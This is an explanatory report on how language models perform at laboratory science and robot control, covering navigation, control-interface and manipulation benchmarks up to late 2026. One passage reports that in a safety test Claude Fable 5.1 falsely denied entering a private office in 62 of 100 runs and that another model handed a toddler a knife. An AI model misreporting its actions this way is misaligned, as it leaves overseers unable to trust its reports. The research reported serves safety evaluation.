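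Assembling DNA was also the one task in the Active Site trial where people with models did slightly worse, and those people had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The model alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between that result and Red Queen Bio's. Its scientists knew how to carry out a protocol and started from one that already worked. They also needed only one very good suggestion, so a bad one just wasted an experiment. A beginner who followed a bad suggestion could lose days without learning why it failed. The 79-fold gain is for the best protocol the scientists found, so we can't tell from it how many of GPT-5's other suggestions failed.

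OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them and returned the data. The aim was to make protein more cheaply using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. According to *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best previous result.

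Robots avoid much of what makes beginners fail, because they can repeat a movement thousands of times without getting tired or careless. But they also narrow the problem. GPT-5 was adjusting the ingredients of a mixture, and the laboratory could make and measure each mixture in much the same way. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the gain to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred ideas at once, rather than to superior intelligence.

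Few laboratories can afford 36,000 tries, so they need to choose each test carefully. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that checking a candidate answer in mathematics or program search costs almost nothing, whereas a biological test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Zitnik describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

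In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well agents choose the next experiment, using 20 decisions from real laboratory records. In the September test, each agent received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to commit to a next step. Graders scored its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, each run once. An agent could also lose marks for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose.

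Other recent tests also involve no physical lab work. In one from OpenAI, models predict how a change to a real protocol will affect the outcome. OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. Everyday data include failed experiments and ambiguous images, so these tasks come closer to judging by eye whether a step worked. The firm Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory workflow the newer GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, but the work was simulated (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*), so the pipettes presumably delivered whatever volume the program requested.

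Working scientists seem to see the same gap. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Even laboratories that run day and night depend on people when a machine goes wrong. Graduate students do some of the repairs and can do them from bed, Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

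## Reading the surroundings and keeping track of position

Most laboratory robots stay in one place, so their software can store the position of every plate and pipette in advance. A robot that crosses a room keeps changing its own position, so it needs a state estimate, which is the agent's current belief about where things are and what condition they are in. If that belief is wrong, the robot can hit a wall even when its plan is sensible.

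### How a robot works out where it is

A robot can estimate its position from its own movements, a method called dead reckoning. If it drove 3 metres, turned right and drove 2 more, geometry gives the place where it should be. This works in the dark, but its errors add up over time. The robot can also use a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) to look for a landmark whose position it already knows. If it recognizes the landmark correctly, it can correct the errors that have built up.

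Errors in heading are serious because their effect grows with distance. A robot that drives a distance *d* at an angle *θ* from its intended direction ends up *d* sin *θ* off course. For 5 degrees over 10 metres, that is 10 × 0.087, or about 0.9 metres, so a robot aiming for the middle of an ordinary doorway would hit the wall beside it.

Small turning errors also add up. Suppose a robot walks a rectangular loop and turns 2 degrees too little at each of four right-hand corners. Its heading is then off by 8 degrees, and it ends up 1.4 metres off course after another 10 metres. If each 2-degree error is randomly too little or too much, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total is 2 × √4, or 4 degrees.

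Navigation software combines movement and landmarks by giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose the wheel sensors put the robot 10.0 metres along a corridor, give or take 0.3. The camera recognizes a door frame, which puts the robot at 9.6 metres, give or take 0.1. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so the camera counts nine times as much as the wheels:

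(1 × 10.0 + 9 × 9.6) / 10 = 9.64 metres

The combined estimate is slightly more precise than the camera's alone. But if the camera system misidentifies one door as the next, the same arithmetic moves the estimate most of the way to the wrong door and lowers its calculated uncertainty. Engineers usually guard against this by having the software reject any reading that differs too much from the prediction.

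An estimate can be wrong because the measurements are noisy, because a necessary one is missing, or because the agent misuses the ones it has. Averaging reduces noise, and another sensor can supply a missing measurement, but neither helps much when the agent draws the wrong conclusion from good measurements.

### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real equipment and businesses to see what goes wrong, tested language models on office errands with a robot. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled platform with a camera, a lidar and a tray but no arms. As the robot drove, its standard software built a map and tracked the robot's position on it, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). The language model could drive a set distance, turn by a set angle, take a photograph,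 view the map, send the robot to a point on it, and exchange messages with people.

Five tasks each covered part of an errand, and a sixth combined them. Six models attempted each task five times. For a human baseline, three people steered the robot from a web page with the same tools the models had. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | Humans |
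|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole errand | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

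*Share of attempts completed in Butter-Bench, October 2025.*

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average. Its 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts, and the 37% of Claude Opus 4.1 is 11, so the order of the leading models means little. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be chance. Missing information can't explain most of it either, because the people had the same photographs and maps. (Waiting for the recipient may be an exception. People also failed at that a third of the time, so the messaging system was probably awkward to use.)

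In one attempt to identify the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 had three packages in view and turned the robot 45 degrees to the right for a closer look at one. It decided that this was too far and turned the robot 90 degrees to the left, then another 90. It then wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up. But its log contained all the turns, which add up to 135 degrees left of where it started, so a right turn of 135 degrees would have brought the packages back into view.

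The models also read the map badly. Each move was limited to 4 metres, so they had to divide the route to the kitchen into stages. They kept choosing points along a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of its five attempts, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck. After enough failed moves, the robot had drifted around a corner and come within 4 metres of the kitchen.

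The limit is artificial, though, since ordinary navigation software can find a path around walls. GPT-5 and Grok 4 never reached the kitchen under the limit, but without it each completed the whole errand in two of five attempts. Someone choosing a model for a delivery robot could therefore leave pathfinding to that software.

Software helps less with the task that every model failed. The map showed where the recipient sat, but the recipient had moved. The robot had to notice that nobody was there, then ask or keep looking. Sharrock and colleagues treat this as a failure of social understanding. It is also a failure to update the state estimate, because the robot should trust a new photograph of an empty chair over a map made from earlier observations.

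Some of the trouble came from missing information about the robot. The models drove it towards stairs until the team told them it had wheels. Even then, they often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps. In one case, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge.

Extra training for robotics made no obvious difference. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained further for reasoning about physical space, averaged 27%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison may be unfair, because Gemini ER 1.5 responds about as fast as Google's smaller Flash model and may be built on it.

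### Making the map

The Butter-Bench models are more than a year old, and later ones are much better at working out a layout from pictures. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent has to produce floor plans for 50 flats, each from about 20 photographs of the inside. The score mainly measures whether the plan connects the right rooms, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect plan. GPT-5.5, among the leaders when the test came out in May 2026, scores 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human score, although the people drew only 12 of the flats. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a more recent robot model from Google, does no better than random guessing.

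A good score here does not mean a robot could steer by the floor plan. The scoring ignores rotation and mirror reversal, so a floor plan with left and right swapped can get full marks, even though a robot following it would turn left where it should turn right. Room sizes barely affect the score, but a robot needs distances in metres to stop before it hits a wall.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether models could write programs to pilot a small drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs split the task into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, using it to fly between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. Its staff wrote a reference program for each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passed if its own program did at least as well in simulation.

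The best of the 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference in at least one of ten simulations on every part except building the map. On average, it reached the reference on only three of the five parts, and its map-building was at about 47% of the reference level.

On the real drone, Claude Fable 5 followed the person more closely than the reference program did, but it couldn't fly between rooms by itself. It steered confidently toward a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Errors in the map had spread to the position estimate and then to the route. More camera frames would not necessarily have solved this, because a drone that matches its view to the wrong map gets the wrong position even if each match is good.

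The model could extract precise facts from a picture by writing software. In one simulation, it estimated the drone camera's tilt to within four degrees by tracing the grout lines between floor tiles to the point where they seemed to meet. Newer models may also draw better maps. Claude Fable 5 scores only 0.386 on the floor-plan test, well below Gemini 4 Carbon.

### A robot dog with no map

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models a harder version of the problem, in which they had to track their position without mapping software. The study, *Claude plays robotics*, covers several kinds of robot, but its navigation tests use a simulated four-legged one. The model set the speed for walking forward, stepping sideways and turning, while a separately trained neural network moved the legs. The model periodically received a picture from a forward-facing camera.

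There were eleven tasks. In two, the model had to find something: a table marked with a large blue X, or a red sphere hidden in a walled arena. Four involved moving through a space: visiting coloured circles in order, crossing a maze, passing through gaps of different widths, and reaching a visible goal behind invisible walls. Two tested memory for places. In one, the model had to return to its starting point after all the markers had vanished, and in the other it had to explore an arena and then answer questions about its layout. Another two required the model to correct for errors, such as a fault that gradually distorted its commands as it patrolled. In the last, the model had to cross the L-shaped hallway open-loop from a map.

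Berman and colleagues ran 100 trials for each model and condition and combined the results into a score from 0 to 100 that gives some credit for partial progress. Claude Mythos Preview had the best score, 54.1, when allowed the most written reasoning. With little reasoning, it scored 40.2. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 40.4 at best, and extra reasoning made little difference. They reported no score for people using the same controls, so the 54.1 can't be compared with the human 95% in Butter-Bench.

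Models could make simple trips to a target but consistently failed when they had to track their position over many moves. Even with practice runs, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a trial on a longer version of the map-only course.

On the task with invisible walls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 3%. A camera can't show such a wall, so the main clue is that the view stops changing as it should when the robot walks. To notice this, the model has to compare what it sees with what its last command should have produced. Opus 4.7 gained 24 points on noticing an incomplete turn, which requires a similar comparison, and 11 points on returning home. Correcting a turn is presumably easier for it than working out the shape of a wall from a series of blocked moves.

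### Why a compass helped and a depth picture did not

To find out what the models lacked, Berman and colleagues gave them extra aids and measured the change in score. A compass, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, raised the score of every configuration tested. A crosshair in the middle of the camera image and a depth image coloured by distance made little difference, though the depth image slightly lowered the stronger models' scores.

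A likely reason is that the compass supplies the heading, which the model otherwise has to calculate from its past turns, and each error in that calculation affects every later position. A compass reading doesn't depend on the previous one, so its errors don't accumulate. If the compass reads 95 degrees after a right-angle turn from zero, the model can detect the 5-degree error and correct it before the robot is 0.9 metres off course.

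The depth picture contains far more data, but it doesn't explicitly include the heading. The model has to find the relevant patch among thousands of coloured points, convert its colour into a distance, and use that to decide the next move. Berman and colleagues suggest that the signal is too spread out for the models to use reliably.

They found a similar contrast with a simulated robot arm. Depth pictures and labelled outlines of objects also had almost no effect there, but a cursor helped. The cursor was a small red X that the model could move over the picture from the gripper's camera to get the name and distance of whatever lay under it. On ten kitchen tasks, with five trials of each, it raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 successes) to 32% (16 successes).

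The depth picture and the cursor both convey distance, so missing distance information can't explain the difference. The cursor gives the distance to one point, chosen by the model, as a number that the model can use directly in its next command. The cursor also names the object, which might explain some of the gain.

Most attempts still failed, with only 16 of 50 succeeding. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* that newer models steering real robot arms were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish their tasks within a practical number of moves. The aids were also simulated and presumably gave exact readings. Steel furniture can disturb a real compass indoors, and a real depth sensor can misread glass or shiny metal.

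Changing the camera view helped only some models. Replacing the forward camera with one that followed behind and above the robot raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The new view helped most on tasks where the model had to keep track of its own position. Few real robots have a camera following behind them, but a heading sensor is cheap.

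In another test on the robot arm, Berman and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions written by a second model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they got little spatial detail from the pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so newer models get information from the pictures that the descriptions leave out, though they can't yet read off distances as well as the cursor does.

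### Glass doors and office corridors

Berman and colleagues also had models control a real robot dog, a Unitree Go2, though they couldn't run enough trials to give success rates. In one task, the dog started with its back to an overturned table marked with a blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 metres) away. Models usually turned until the table came into view and then walked towards it, but many stopped more than a metre short. Some older models veered to one side and reported getting nearer while the distance grew.

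Grok 4.1 Fast started the same task facing a glass door, saw the table reflected in the glass, and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. The camera image was clear and the model recognized the table correctly, but it misjudged where the table stood. A depth estimate from the camera would probably not have helped, since a reflected table appears to stand some way behind the glass.

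The crosshair had mixed effects on the real robot dog. In one hallway, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the corridor drifting to the left of the crosshair, worked out that the dog was facing too far right, and corrected its heading. In another run, it judged a small bin to be out of the way because it was left of the crosshair. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg on it, and dragged it for a couple of metres.

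A crosshair marks the line along which the centre of the robot will travel, but a robot dog about 30 centimetres wide needs 15 centimetres of free floor on each side of that line. An object 1 metre away is in the way if it lies within about 9 degrees of the crosshair, and at 5 metres the angle is less than 2 degrees. The model needed to combine the bin's direction with its distance and the dog's width, but the crosshair showed only the direction.

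No model could guide the dog once around the office corridors using vision alone, despite the researchers' attempts to help. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others misjudged their position and turned again before they had entered the next corridor. Models that turned too far or not far enough often became disoriented and set off in the opposite direction.

Many robot vacuum cleaners can map a floor and find their way back to a charger, so ordinary software can keep track of position in a corridor. In *Project Fetch*, a separate Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 completed five tasks with a robot dog in about 12 minutes on average, including connecting to its camera and lidar by itself and writing a program to detect a beach ball (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). The faster of two human teams, which had help from an older Claude model, had needed 264 minutes. But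 Opus 4.7 could not steer the ball home, which requires seeing where the ball has rolled after each push and adjusting the next one.

### Later models

Models have improved quickly since July. By November, general language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished the course on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 got no further than 45% in three attempts.

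This test used a real car on real ground, a clear advance on dragging a bin down a hallway. But GPT-6 Astra drove slowly, taking 5 minutes 22 seconds to cover 135 metres, or about 1.5 kilometres per hour. The rules also let a car stray up to 4 metres from the centre of the course, an error that would usually put an indoor robot in another room.

At least some models still have trouble stopping when they should. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but often failed to end the task properly. The robot dogs that halted short of the table had a similar problem, though they may just have misjudged the distance.

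*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the newest Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in a home.

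In 62 of 100 runs of one situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. Its position estimate in those runs was at least partly right, but its report was false. Anyone who needs to know where a robot has been should check its recorded track instead of asking the model.

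## Moving a robot

Even a robot that knows exactly where it is has to turn each decision into motor forces, computed many times a second. A language model can compute these forces itself or leave that to other software. In the July 2026 tests at Anthropic, Berman and colleagues found that this choice, together with the type of robot, affected the score as much as the choice of model did.

### The ladder of control interfaces

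Berman and colleagues compared four control interfaces, ranging from the most detailed commands to the least detailed. In the most detailed, the model sets the torque (turning force) of every motor at every step. Balancing a pole on a motorized hinge takes one number per step. The Unitree Go2, the robot dog used in the navigation tests, requires torques for 12 joints at once, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid, requires 29.

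One rung up, the model writes a program that sets the torques. For the pole, the heart of it could be a single line:

torque = −(*a* × lean) − (*b* × speed of lean)

The first term pushes the pole back towards upright, and the second slows it so that it doesn't swing past. The model picks *a* and *b*, runs the program, checks the results and revises. The program is closed-loop because it reads the sensors at every step, but the model sees the results only after the run.

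On the third rung, the model trains a controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation. The model writes a rule that awards points, for example for keeping the robot's body high off the floor, and designs a small neural network. The network then runs in up to 32 simulations at once, and the training software adjusts it towards movements that earn more points.

The highest level is a pretrained policy. A policy is software, usually a neural network, that converts sensor readings into the robot's next movement. A pretrained policy moved the robot dog's legs in the navigation tests.

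| Control interface | What the model produces | What moves the robot between the model's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A force for each joint | Nothing new |
| Written controller | A program | The program |
| Trained controller | A scoring rule and a training set-up | The network that results |
| Pretrained policy | A short command, such as a speed and a direction | A network that someone else trained |

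### Eighty-three commands a second

Legged robots fall over unless something keeps correcting their lean. Treat a humanoid as a rigid pole that pivots at the ankles, with its weight 0.7 metres above the floor. A small lean then grows as

lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × cosh(*t* / 0.27)

where 0.27 seconds is √(0.7/9.8). After the first moments, the lean doubles about every 0.19 seconds, and a lean of a tenth of a degree puts the robot on the floor in about two seconds.

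Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the joints in real time takes one command about every 12 milliseconds. Models answering without written reasoning took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The leaning humanoid would fall before its next command arrived.

To get a meaningful result, Berman and colleagues had to pause the simulator while the model composed each command. Balancing for two seconds at 83 commands a second takes 166 commands, which the models need between 7 and 14 minutes to produce. The researchers disclose the pause, and it was a sensible way to test what the models could do if they answered faster. But it means the direct-control scores describe a robot whose surroundings stop moving while the model composes each command. The pause helps the second and third rungs much less, because a finished program or network runs at full speed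 without the model.

Images and reasoning add to the delay. A turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds. When Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reasoned a lot, they typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and occasionally up to three minutes. The extra reasoning rarely improved their control of the robots.

### Balancing, standing and grasping

Berman and colleagues averaged the scores for each robot and task, excluding the navigation tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. It is useful for comparing models but isn't a success rate, because it mixes partial progress on very different tasks.

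The newer Claude models wrote programs that balanced the Go2 robot dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs nearly as good but did far worse when they set the torques themselves. When setting the torques directly, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the dog balanced but couldn't get it to stand up, including in trials that started with it on its back.

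Results were weaker on the two-legged G1 robot. Newer models kept it balanced for longer when it started upright, but no model got it up from a collapsed position. The models still didn't solve this when they were given a graphics processor and four hours per session to train a controller.

Falls in the simulator also do no damage, whereas a real humanoid may break something when it falls. On the simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole, newer models mostly did no better than older ones on the first attempt and pulled ahead by learning from failures. Only a few models balanced the legged robots well on the first attempt.

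A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it can hold still while the model generates its next command. Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulator for the arm. The model sent seven numbers to control the hand's movement, rotation and grip, so it did not have to set torques. It received camera images and force readings in return. Each model made 200 attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 attempts.

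Newer models reached, touched and grasped objects more often than older ones, but they still rarely completed the task. Claude Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes. As with the machining plans, scores for partial progress are a poor guide to how many tasks a model completes.

Models that write programs for robots also depend on functions that people have prepared. The Decoder describes CaP-X, a test of how well models write such programs, by researchers at Nvidia and three American universities. None of the twelve models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best ones failed without functions designed by people. Letting the models use more computation on each task helped.

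### What a VLA does

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the banana on the plate", outputs the next small movement of the robot's hand, then repeats with a new image. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Google researchers made the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023. They took a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it output the gripper's position and rotation instead of words.

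The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. That is too slow for many jobs, but several times faster than the models in Anthropic's tests.

VLAs learn movement from examples, which people have to produce. For MolmoAct 2, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, collected about 700 hours of examples of two robot arms folding towels, scanning groceries, plugging in phones and clearing tables. A VLA trained this way can acquire some tacit knowledge, such as how to approach a cup. But it may fail when a task differs from its examples, even if each movement is similar to one in them.

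### Supervising a VLA

An obvious arrangement is to have the VLA make the movements and a language model check them. Berman and colleagues tried this with MolmoAct, the predecessor of MolmoAct 2. At each step the VLA proposed seven numbers to control the hand, and the language model could accept them, edit them or send its own. It could also change the instruction given to the VLA.

On the 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every language model did far better with the VLA than by controlling the arm directly, but every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Older models lost most of the VLA's performance, while the best newer ones kept most of it. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse here than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode the VLA more often, including when the VLA's proposal would have worked.

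The researchers then built three new tasks from the same kitchen scenes, and MolmoAct never completed any of them in their trials. Several models, including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, now did better than the VLA alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks.

Both results can come from the same supervisor. Suppose, in an invented example, that a supervisor rescues half of the attempts the VLA would have failed and spoils a tenth of those it would have completed. If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time alone, the pair succeeds

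(0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.86

or 86% of the time, so supervision costs four points. If the VLA never succeeds, there is nothing to spoil, and the pair succeeds 50% of the time. A supervisor is therefore worth having only if it can tell which kind of task it faces. SayCan had a separate network to estimate whether a skill would work, but these models had to judge it from the pictures.

To see how well they judged, Berman and colleagues counted how often each model passed on the VLA's command unchanged. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it about as often on the new tasks, where it was failing, as on the familiar ones, so they were not really checking it. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed it more than any other model on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones. They could often recognize a bad proposal, then, though they couldn't always think of a better one. (The count is strict, because changing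 one of the seven numbers slightly counts as not following.)

The result on new tasks is weaker evidence than the result on familiar ones. It rests on 36 attempts per model rather than 200, and the researchers chose tasks on which the VLA scored zero, so supervision could not lower the score. Still, it shows that a language model can get some use out of a VLA that cannot do the tasks alone.

### Testing the model with its tools

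Judged by the direct-control results alone, these models seem hardly able to use a robot arm. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do inside a robot system, because anyone deploying a robot would give the model a competent controller. This matters for safety as well as for buying decisions, since a model that looks harmless when it has to set torques may be capable once someone connects it to a VLA.

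Testing the language model and the controller together can mislead in the other direction, because the model may get credit for the controller's work. In the machining tests, *MillBill*'s standard software scored nearly as well with the language model switched off. Anyone testing a robot needs results for the model alone, the controller alone and the two together, both on tasks the controller was designed or trained to do and on tasks it wasn't.

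*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tests OpenAI's September model with and without such help. In one arrangement, GPT-6 Astra corrected the target or moved the gripper into a good starting position before a VLA called π0.5 took over. Together they completed 48% of a set of tasks from RoboDojo, a robot manipulation benchmark. Over 50 attempts, the pair used 625 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the arm alone. A humanoid with pretrained whole-body controllers beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

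A higher-level interface isn't always better, though. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several interfaces on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When GPT-6 Astra chose from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple object-selection test. When it worked from camera images and steered the arms itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, against 30% for conventional control software. These results come from one company and one robot. A plausible explanation is that a menu can leave out movements the model needs. A VLA still lets the model edit each movement.

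### Project Fetch

Many robots come with a walking controller, so the practical job is often to write software around it. Anthropic tested people on this kind of work in Project Fetch, the source of the beach-ball trial described earlier. In August 2025, the company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then by steering it with a program they had written, and finally with a program that made the dog fetch the ball by itself.

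On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Differences between the people could account for some of the gap, since there was only one team on each side. Neither team got the robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the first team used, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

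In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds for those four tasks, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude. The people had struggled to choose among several ways of reading the dog's sensors, but Opus 4.7 quickly found a good one. It wrote about 1,000 lines of code, compared with more than 10,000 for the team with Claude.

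Opus 4.7 could get the robot dog into position behind the ball, but it failed to bring the ball home because it controlled its pushes poorly. The robot was capable of the task, since people using the handheld controller managed it after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Nobody asked Opus 4.7 to control the legs, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle lower-level control.

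### Robot arms in late 2026

General models can now do useful things with a robot arm without a VLA, which is the largest change since July. Isola names two companies working on this, Robocurve and Waddle Labs. Robocurve, a two-person start-up, tests robots because, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, nobody can tell how good the robots in demonstration videos really are.

*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Robocurve's finding that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 75% to nearly 100% for the bowl and from about 1% to 32% for the puzzle. They don't overlap, so the difference between the tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

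Inserting a piece into a slot requires much more precise positioning than dropping a block into a bowl, where the block can be released some way off centre. *RoboDojo* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, notes that in its insertion tasks, small errors in the arm's path can stop a part from going in. Astra sets the position of the gripper, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles that put it there, so any error in that position carries directly into the movement.

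Astra is also slow. Williams reports that it pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement and is much too large to run on the robot, so the robot loses its controller if the internet connection drops. 机器之心 reports that when someone let Astra control how a four-legged robot walked, at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted only 5 seconds.

In September, Astra cost $0.94 per run and Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, cost $2.12, according to Robocurve figures cited in *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026). The cost per completed task can be far higher because it includes failed attempts. Playground found in November that the leading language model completed one in ten attempts at the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Each attempt therefore took roughly 3 minutes and cost $11.50, so most of the time and money went on attempts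 that failed.

Waddle Labs sells a service in which agents break a goal into tasks, write the control programs, call a VLA where they need one and check the outcome. Extruct's profile of the company says this produces a working controller in about 20 minutes, but the profile is a product description and doesn't say how often the controller works. Robocurve's own launch announcement is similarly vague in saying that Claude Fable 5 "sometimes" outperformed MolmoAct 2 on simple tasks.

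Viral videos are even weaker evidence. In the best known, Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150. An OpenAI employee made the video, and the good painting came after five iterations. The video shows that Astra can do this, but not how often it succeeds. Rivière and Denain (2026) write in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration "may be brittle in deployment".

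The best evidence of rapid progress comes from the robotics company XDOF, which tests models on 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. People label every failed grasp and collision. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. A doubling over 480 attempts is far too large to be luck. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts, but it still failed more than half the time overall.

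Precision has begun to improve as well. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a sharp rise over the next three months. It suggests that developers may have started training their models specifically for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding scores predict. Ilie and colleagues had said in June that Claude's gains came from general improvement, not concerted work on robotics.

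Specialized policies are still better than general models at complicated movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October simulation test in which four leading general models beat specialized policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the best specialized policy at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. A sentence can supply this kind of practical knowledge, but only if someone knows the model lacks it.

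Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated G1, the same humanoid that no model had been able to get off the floor in July. Each model practiced each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, probably by relying on ready-made walking software, since earlier models had balanced the robot badly on their own.

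GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Those tasks need accurate movements, but the objects are rigid and stay roughly where the robot expects them. Loading a dishwasher and doing laundry went much worse: in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine and finished the job.

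## Noticing that a plan has failed and changing it

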